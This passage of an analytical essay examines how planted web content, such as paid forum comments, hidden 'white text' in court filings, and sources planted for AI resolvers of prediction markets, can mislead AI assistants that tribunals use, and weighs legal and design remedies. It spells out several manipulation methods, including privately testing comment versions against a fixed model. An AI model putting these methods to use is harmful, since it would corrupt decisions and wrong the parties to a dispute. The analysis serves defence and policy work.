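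People who can't get a credential or don't trust one are most at risk of exclusion. Adler and colleagues list access, free expression and the power of issuers among the problems designers must solve. A worker at the weedkiller factory who wants to post anonymously about a leak would have to trust that the cryptography works as promised. Asking for a social security number instead would be worse for that worker, and Conitzer and Yokoo thought it would doom most online services because users dislike it so much.

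Reddit has chosen a narrower check. In March 2026 it announced that it would ask only accounts that behave like bots to verify that a human runs them, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. The methods include Face ID and passkeys, which let people sign in by unlocking a device. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* reports that the company prefers outside verifiers that don't reveal users' identities to Reddit. These checks can stop a program, but a person who passes them may still be running a dozen accounts by hand.

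### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users write notes that add context to a post and rate notes written by others. The number of people who find a note helpful matters, but the note appears in public only if they include people who usually disagree with each other.

The software learns these divisions from past ratings. In simplified form, it predicts each rating like this:

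rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term is large when a rater and a note lean the same way, so it accounts for support that comes from shared views. The software uses only the note's helpfulness to decide whether to publish it.

A gardening forum could rate comments in the same way. Suppose 80% of its raters like garden chemicals and 20% are organic gardeners.

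| Comment | Support among chemical users | Support among organic gardeners | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Best weedkiller I've ever used" | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| "Works well, but wear a mask" | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The first comment has the higher average, but a system like Community Notes would favour the second. Another hundred fans of the product would raise the first comment's average but do little to raise its helpfulness score.

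To get around this, the agency needs accounts on both sides. Its staff could spend some months rating comments as an organic gardener would, and then support the weedkiller. Blocking a comment is easier, because the agency only has to remove one side's support. Truong and colleagues simulated the algorithm in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) and found that bad-faith raters making up 5% to 20% of all raters could suppress helpful notes of their choice. The simulation doesn't show how often anyone does this on X.

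The method assumes that the division in past ratings is relevant to the question being judged. Political arguments on X often split people in familiar ways, but a weedkiller's effect on lungs may have nothing to do with how people feel about organic gardening. An obscure brand may also attract too few raters for the software to learn anything. Even when the method works, it can silence people whose experience one side refuses to believe. If gardeners who use chemicals dismiss every report of a cough, even true reports won't appear.

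### Paying for honest answers

The tribunal could also ask gardeners directly and pay them. It can't check whether a particular gardener coughed, but it can compare answers, which works because one person's experience is a clue to another's. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced this approach in 2005 as "peer prediction".

Suppose 60% of users cough after spraying a harmful weedkiller, 10% cough after spraying a harmless one, and a new product is at first equally likely to be either. A gardener who coughed has reason to suspect the product, and should estimate a 53% chance that another user coughed too. A gardener who didn't cough should estimate 25%. The tribunal pairs users at random and pays each $1 if their answers about coughing match. If everyone else is honest, a gardener earns the most on average by being honest too. One who coughed expects 53 cents for saying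 so and 47 cents for denying it.

That difference is less than six cents, so the company could buy a false answer for very little. The gardeners could also earn more by colluding. Honest answers match 67% of the time and earn an average of 67 cents, but if all the gardeners agree to say "no cough", each gets the full dollar.

Later designs, starting with one by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh in 2013, give each person several questions and subtract the agreement expected by chance, so giving the same answer every time earns nothing. But colluders can still agree on answers that vary, for example by reporting a cough for every product except the company's.

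Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, also asks people to predict what others will say. It rewards accurate predictions, and it rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

The average prediction is a geometric mean. The method depends on people treating their own experience as typical. Gardeners who coughed expect coughing to be more common than other people do, so they also expect the share of people answering "cough" to exceed the average prediction.

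In the table, 30% of honest gardeners coughed and everyone predicted 20%. The agency then fills 40 of the 100 places with colluders, who all answer "no cough" but predict that only 20% of people will give that answer.

| | Actual share | Average prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cough", all honest | 30% | 20% | +0.41 |
| "No cough", all honest | 70% | 80% | −0.13 |
| "Cough", with 40 colluders | 18% | 35% | −0.66 |
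| "No cough", with 40 colluders | 82% | 46% | +0.58 |

The colluders have made their own answer look surprisingly common, so honest gardeners now lose by reporting that they coughed. If predictions count as much as answers, the colluders lose more on their absurd predictions than they gain, but the company can reimburse them.

*Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a post by Gensyn, which is developing its own system for settling bets, points out that peer prediction assumes people answer at the same time and don't communicate. Members of a gardening forum communicate constantly, so peer prediction payments are better suited to a private survey. Even there, they work only if the reward for honesty is larger than what an interested party would pay for a lie.

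The tribunal could make lying harder to organise by choosing the respondents at random. If 50,000 people bought the weedkiller and the tribunal surveys 200 of them, an agency paying forty buyers to lie would have an average of 0.16 of them in the sample. To control a tenth of the answers, it would have to recruit about 5,000 buyers, and one of them would probably reveal the scheme. A sample of 200 would be enough to estimate the share of users who coughed to within about six percentage points.

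Random sampling needs a complete list of buyers, and perhaps only the company has one. Even that list would omit gardeners who paid cash. People who coughed may also be more willing to reply, and anyone who wanted to stay anonymous would have to trust the surveyor with a name and address. Still, random sampling is the only one of these methods that stops the company from choosing who speaks.

### Fixing the judge and the sources in advance

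Prediction markets have a similar problem with whoever settles the bets. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposes using a language model to settle them and fixing its setup before betting opens. The market's creator records the exact model version, the exact prompt and the sources the model may read on a blockchain, where nobody can quietly change them. Traders can inspect these choices and stay away if they don't like them.

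Hall works with the research lab of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain companies, and advises such companies himself. His proposal would benefit that industry, but he is open about the proposal's weaknesses. Someone could plant a story in one of the named sources, which he thinks would be expensive at a major outlet but possible at a smaller one. He therefore recommends using several independent sources. Someone could also try to poison the model's training data, though they would have to do it long before the bet existed. Hall accepts that the model will make mistakes and argues that traders can allow for them if they know which model will be used.

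An arrangement like this stops anyone from choosing a more favorable model or prompt after the event, but the agency could use the same model and prompt to test a thousand versions of a comment in private and publish only the one that worked best, much as CORE revised product descriptions to suit a model's rankings. The tribunal could reduce this risk by publishing a list of acceptable models and drawing one at random after the evidence closes. The agency would then need a comment that worked on most of them.

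If the chosen model is biased against people who write poor English, traders can allow for that by betting less or refusing the bet, but the parties to a dispute often have to accept the tribunal.

The contents of the listed sources can still change, so the tribunal would also need a snapshot, a copy of the pages saved before the dispute began. The company would then have to plant stories before it knew which tribunal would hear the claims. A later cutoff can let planted stories through. In testing AI resolvers, Kota filtered sources by date but allowed anything published up to a day after the bet was settled. That excludes later commentary but not stories planted while people are still betting. A stated publication date is also easy to fake, so the tribunal should rely on the date an archive saved the page.

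A snapshot doesn't stop a campaign that began before it was taken. The company will probably hear of the first complaints before anyone sues, and an industry or state may plant material years ahead, as Monsanto did with its glyphosate review. The rule also excludes what honest people write after the cut-off. A gardener whose cough began the following spring could file evidence as a claimant, but the assistant wouldn't see her forum posts. A snapshot also can't settle questions about later events, such as whether a minister resigned last Friday.

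### Bonds and challenges

In UMA's system for settling bets, anyone who proposes an answer must post a bond, a deposit they lose if the answer proves wrong. Kota explains that the answer stands unless someone posts a bond of their own and challenges it within a set period of between two hours and two days. Challengers dispute about 1.5% of proposals. If a dispute goes to a vote, token holders who vote incorrectly lose some of their tokens.

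If p is the chance that someone challenges a false answer and wins, proposing one pays when

(1 − p) × gain > p × bond

If a liar stands to gain $100,000 and has a 90% chance of being successfully challenged, a bond of about $11,000 is enough to deter them. If the chance is only 10%, the bond has to be $900,000. The bond therefore works only if somebody is watching for lies and the final vote is honest.

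The vote is the weaker part. Gensyn cites a May 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation that found nine accounts held nearly half of the voting power in Polymarket disputes. In more than 300 disputes over the previous year, at least one voter had an open bet on the market.

Gensyn would have an AI system with a fixed model and prompt give the first answer, and then require far more than half the votes to overturn it. Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the threshold is 95%. To overturn a correct answer, an attacker needs 95% of the votes. To protect a wrong one, just over 5% is enough, because the honest voters can no longer reach the threshold. Gensyn measures the danger in each case by multiplying how often it arises by the share of votes the attacker can do without:

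- **The AI is right:** 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%
- **The AI is wrong:** 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%

This assumes that nobody can influence how often the AI is wrong. If a planted story made it wrong half the time on one question, the second figure would rise to 47.5%, and the high threshold would protect the error. Gensyn acknowledges the problem of manipulated sources and leaves it for later work.

The tribunal could use bonds more modestly. If an expert for the company relies on the forum thread, the company could deposit $50,000 as a guarantee that nobody paid for the comments. The claimants' lawyers would then have a financial reason to investigate, and the company would risk losing the deposit if it hired an agency. But when an assistant finds the thread by itself, there is no party to ask for a deposit. Requiring deposits from commenters would drive away the honest ones, since few gardeners would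 stake even $100 to mention a cough. A gardener who posts under a pseudonym would also have to reveal their name to answer a challenge, or lose the money.

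## What do procedural law and regulation already require?

Bonds and random surveys would be new to most tribunals, but courts have long had rules about what a judge may read and who may contact the judge. These rules would keep some planted text out of a decision, but only if someone finds out that the AI assistant read it.

### What a judge may look up

The closed record is part of a wider right to a fair hearing. Suttle and Lillis quote the legal scholar Peter Cane, who says this includes a right to a decision based solely on material that the parties could see and answer. They add that the ancient version of the principle also had a practical purpose, since a decision-maker who has heard everyone is more likely to decide correctly.

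In the United States, the American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct, which most states follow in some form, bars judges from investigating the facts of a case themselves, online or offline. It also generally bars *ex parte* communications, meaning contact with the judge about a pending case without the other side's knowledge. In 2017 the association advised that judges may read about a subject for general background but should not look up facts that matter to the outcome. What users think of the weedkiller probably matters to the outcome. If a judge may not search for that online, the judge presumably may not have an AI assistant search for it either.

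Judges can accept some facts without evidence, a practice called judicial notice. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, such a fact must be beyond reasonable dispute, either because people in the area generally know it or because a source whose accuracy can't reasonably be questioned confirms it. The phase of the moon on a certain night would qualify, but a claim supported only by forum comments, or by an AI summary of them, would not.

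These limits are much looser for law than for facts. A judge may research the law freely, so the limits don't stop an assistant from finding a company's blog post about the deadline for suing. The federal rule on judicial notice also doesn't cover general facts that help a court decide what the law should be, such as the research on punitive damages that Exxon helped fund.

Judges disagree about when a court may do its own factual research. In *Rowe v. Gibson* (2015), a prisoner complained that he could not take his heartburn drug at the right times. Judge Richard Posner consulted medical websites, and the federal appeals court revived the claim. Posner cited the websites, so everyone could see what he had read. He said they only helped to show that there was a real dispute for a trial to settle. In dissent, Judge David Hamilton objected to a court doing its own factual research.

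Arbitrators often have more freedom. English law lets a tribunal investigate facts on its own initiative, unless the parties agree otherwise, but each side must have a reasonable chance to answer the case against it. Similarly, under the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's 2024 guidelines on AI, an arbitrator should not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, where practical, letting them comment.

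### Would the parties see the sources?

Parties often would not know if a court had used AI in their case. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers England and Wales, notes that judges generally need not describe the research behind a judgment. In the United States, Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* warns that courts' practices on AI vary and are not always public, so lawyers can't assume they will know when a court has used software to read a filing.

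When a US agency's decision in a formal hearing rests on official notice of a material fact outside the record, a party who asks must get a chance to rebut that fact. But if the fact comes from a web page found by an AI assistant, the claimants may not know there is anything to rebut, because the assistant's links go to the tribunal member and the final ruling may not mention them.

A losing party who learns about the search afterwards could challenge the result. Ben Ammar and Shearman (2026), in *Prompt Injection*, expect such challenges in arbitration if hidden instructions have tainted an opponent's AI-assisted review. When the winner tried to enforce the award, the losing party would argue that the process was unfair and that enforcement would violate public policy. The weedkiller claimants could make a similar argument about web pages that the tribunal's own assistant found, if they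 learned about them.

### Secret messages and public posts

*Elliott*, the Connecticut case about hidden instructions in court filings, contains the fullest American discussion so far of manipulating AI that reads documents for a court. According to *When the Filing Talks to the Machine* (Kumar and Kumar, 2026), Judge Spader had to decide whether the hidden text was misconduct even though no AI system had acted on it, and whether he could punish it even though the court's rules did not mention it.

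Spader answered yes to both questions. The attempt itself was wrong, so its failure was no defence. Connecticut's new rule on generative AI requires people to check their own tools' output, but it does not cover manipulating what another person's tool reads. He relied instead on the duty of candour (honesty toward the court) and on a court's inherent power to protect its proceedings. A filing is addressed to both the judge and the opponent, who must be able to assume that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote", as Berman quotes him.

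Spader compared the hidden text to an *ex parte* communication, because the other side could neither see nor answer it. He noted that Elliott could have raised the court's possible use of AI "in plain, visible words".

The comparison is weaker for the contented gardener's comment, because it is written in plain, visible words that the claimants can read and reply to. Similarly, a newspaper column about a pending case is not a private message to the judge, even if its author hopes the judge will read it.

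However, posting a reply on the forum does not put it before the tribunal. The claimants don't know which of a thousand pages the assistant will fetch, and they can't answer all of them. A tribunal that relies on the comment without telling them has treated them unfairly, even if an honest gardener wrote it.

The agency has also hidden who wrote the comment. Spader's reasoning about candour fits this better than his comparison with a secret message, because the reader sees every word but is wrong about the author. But a duty of candour normally covers what parties and their lawyers tell the court, and nobody filed this comment with the court.

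If the company's lawyers knew about the agency and filed the thread as evidence, they would be misleading the tribunal in the ordinary way. They might have a duty to act even if the assistant found the thread by itself. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer who knows that a client has committed fraud related to the case must take steps to correct it, if necessary by telling the tribunal. The company would argue that anonymous praise on a forum was marketing, unrelated to the case. Its lawyers may also not know about the agency if the marketing department hired it.

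Lee and Wood (2026) observe in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* that most AI policies share the gap in Connecticut's rule because they check the answer but not the document that produced it. Lee and Wood recommend inspecting documents before the software reads them, which would catch hidden text but not the gardener's comment.

### What the law can punish

The US Constitution protects most comment on pending cases. In *Bridges v. California* (1941), the Supreme Court overturned contempt convictions against a union leader and a newspaper that had commented on pending cases, because their words had not posed a clear and present danger to justice. The Court later protected anonymous political leaflets. Courts would probably strike down a law against anonymous opinions about ongoing disputes. Such a law would also silence people with useful information, such as a factory worker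 who wants to report a leak anonymously.

In *Noerr*, a 1961 case about astroturfing, railroads had paid a public relations firm for attacks on the trucking industry that seemed to come from independent groups, in order to win favourable laws. The Supreme Court held that the campaign did not violate antitrust law, because people may petition the government even if their motives are selfish and their methods unethical. In 1972 it added that misrepresentations tolerated in politics need not be tolerated in court. The weedkiller campaign fits neither case neatly, because the agency posts in public but hopes to influence a tribunal. The 1972 case probably applies if the claimants can prove that aim, which would usually require an internal email.

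Evidence is also hard to get. In *Doe v. 2TheMart.com* (2001), a federal court refused to order the disclosure of the names of anonymous message-board users who were not parties to the lawsuit. It required proof that the names were directly relevant to a central issue and that the information was unavailable elsewhere. The claimants' lawyers may do better to request the company's marketing invoices than to ask the forum for the gardener's name.

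Consumer law is more promising because it generally doesn't protect deceptive advertising. Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned businesses from writing or buying fake reviews and testimonials. The ban on fake reviews applies to sites that exist at least partly to publish reviews, which may exclude a gardening forum, but the comment might still count as a fake testimonial. American law also treats a hidden payment for an endorsement as deceptive, so it could apply to the forty real gardeners who were paid for truthful comments. Britain banned fake reviews in April 2025, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

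The maximum US penalty for 2025 is about $53,000 per violation, so forty comments could cost the company $2.1 million. But with a 5% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to be $39 million to make the campaign unprofitable. Consumer law also does little about a claimant who invents a cough, because she isn't selling anything, or about an article on the deadline for suing, because it isn't a review.

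Other disclosure laws each cover one kind of campaigner. The Foreign Agents Registration Act can apply when a state pays for posts about its human rights record, but it generally exempts private commerce, so a foreign weedkiller company would rarely have to register. In February 2025 the Justice Department said it would bring criminal charges under the act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage.

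Lawyers in a case may not make public statements that are substantially likely to prejudice it. The official comment on the American Bar Association's model rule suggests juries in criminal trials are the most sensitive to publicity and arbitration may be among the least affected. This ranking assumes professionals can ignore what they read in the news, but they may not be able to if an AI assistant reads the news for them and presents it as research.

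The Supreme Court also requires an *amicus* brief, in which an outsider offers views on someone else's case, to state whether a party's lawyer helped write it and who else paid for its preparation. The rule doesn't cover the studies the brief cites. In the Georgia-Pacific papers, even a statement of who had paid left out the lawyers' role.

### Rules written for AI

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the developers and users of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems intended to help courts research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. They also include similar systems in arbitration and other private dispute resolution, if the outcome legally binds at least one side.

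Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a tool that only retrieves documents is generally not high-risk, while one that draws conclusions from them probably is. The weedkiller tribunal's assistant would probably be high-risk, because it turns many web pages into an account of what people think. A plain search tool generally would not be, even though a planted page can mislead a judge just by appearing at the top of its results.

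Much of the earlier evidence concerns tools outside the category. The category depends on what the provider intends the system for, so a general chatbot that an intern opens may not count. The draft guidelines also exclude tools for the parties' own lawyers, so the category would not cover an attempt to mislead the other side's AI assistant. A court-appointed expert may be acting on the court's behalf, unlike one hired by the company.

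The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their output by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must guard against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. A comment that the agency plants and the system retrieves is an input designed to mislead. But anyone may post on a forum, so it is unclear in what sense the agency is unauthorised. A developer could also deny that reading a forum is a vulnerability. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. interpret these provisions as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, and find shortcomings in them. A regulator could reasonably ask a developer to test for planted comments, but this would place no duty on the agency.

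These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets December 2, 2027 as their starting date for court and arbitration tools. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A private arbitration provider could therefore keep using an older system for years without meeting these duties.

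The English judicial guidance on AI already applies to clerks and assistants as well as judges. It warns about hidden "white text" and about deliberate misinformation in the data behind AI tools. It describes AI as a poor way to find new information that a judge can't verify, and advises against using it for legal research. But it presents chatbots mainly as products of their training data and does not discuss live web search. It also advises checking AI output for accuracy, but this would not expose a planted comment.

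American and arbitral guidance is mostly about responsibility and disclosure. In interim guidance of July 2025, the US federal judiciary warned against delegating core judicial functions to AI and asked users to consider whether to disclose their use of it. In March 2025 the American Arbitration Association advised arbitrators to disclose AI use that materially affects the process or their reasoning. Ben Ammar and Shearman report that the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' 2025 guideline emphasises fairness and equality between the parties, and suggest using its templates to agree on AI rules at the first case management meeting. A Singapore government guide of March 2026 names prompt injection as a risk.

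Disclosing that a tribunal used AI does not tell the parties what the AI read. The same limit applies to a 2025 change to EU rules on consumer disputes, which gives parties a right to know about automated decision-making and to request human review. Even if they request a review, the reviewer may be looking at the same planted comment that the AI read.

### Three possible remedies

A tribunal could ban its AI assistant from searching the open web, or allow searches and give the parties every source. Legislators could also punish people who post about a dispute without disclosing their stake in it.

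| Remedy | Main cost | What it would reach | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban open-web search | Loses honest public information | Pages the assistant would have found | Training data, filed exhibits and the parties' own tools |
| Disclose every source | Time to read and answer the pages | Retrieved pages about facts or law | Training data and the parties' own tools |
| Penalise undisclosed interested posting | Investigations and a risk to anonymous speech | In principle, posts by any route | Posters whom nobody identifies or who are out of reach |

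A ban does little harm where the parties can supply the evidence themselves. For example, the claimants can testify about their experience with the weedkiller, and the company can call satisfied customers. A ban is harder to justify for legal research, which judges have always done for themselves, though the assistant could still search official databases. A ban is also hard to enforce when ordinary search engines display AI summaries.

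Disclosure should include saved copies of everything the assistant fetched, because the agency can edit or delete a comment later. In the Cornell Tech team's filtering test, Co-STORM normally used about 12 pages per question. If each were a 1,000-word thread, a lawyer could read them in about an hour. At $400 an hour, the reading would cost $1 for each of the 400 claims. For a marketplace dispute over a $40 parcel, an hour of anyone's time would cost too much, so a ban makes more sense.

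If the claimants' lawyers saw the comment, they could argue that the tribunal should ignore an anonymous witness, and they would know what to investigate, though not who had planted the comment. In the earlier example, the campaign stopped being worthwhile once the chance of exposure reached about 20%. If the lawyers' arguments also halved the comment's effect, a chance of about 10% would be enough.

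Of these remedies, only penalties could deter a campaign aimed at training data or at an opponent's AI assistant. They should cover only parties and the people they pay, and only posts that hide a stake in a dispute. To be effective, they would need a high detection rate or very large fines. Disclosing the sources would help with detection, since an investigator could start from the twelve pages the assistant read instead of the whole web.
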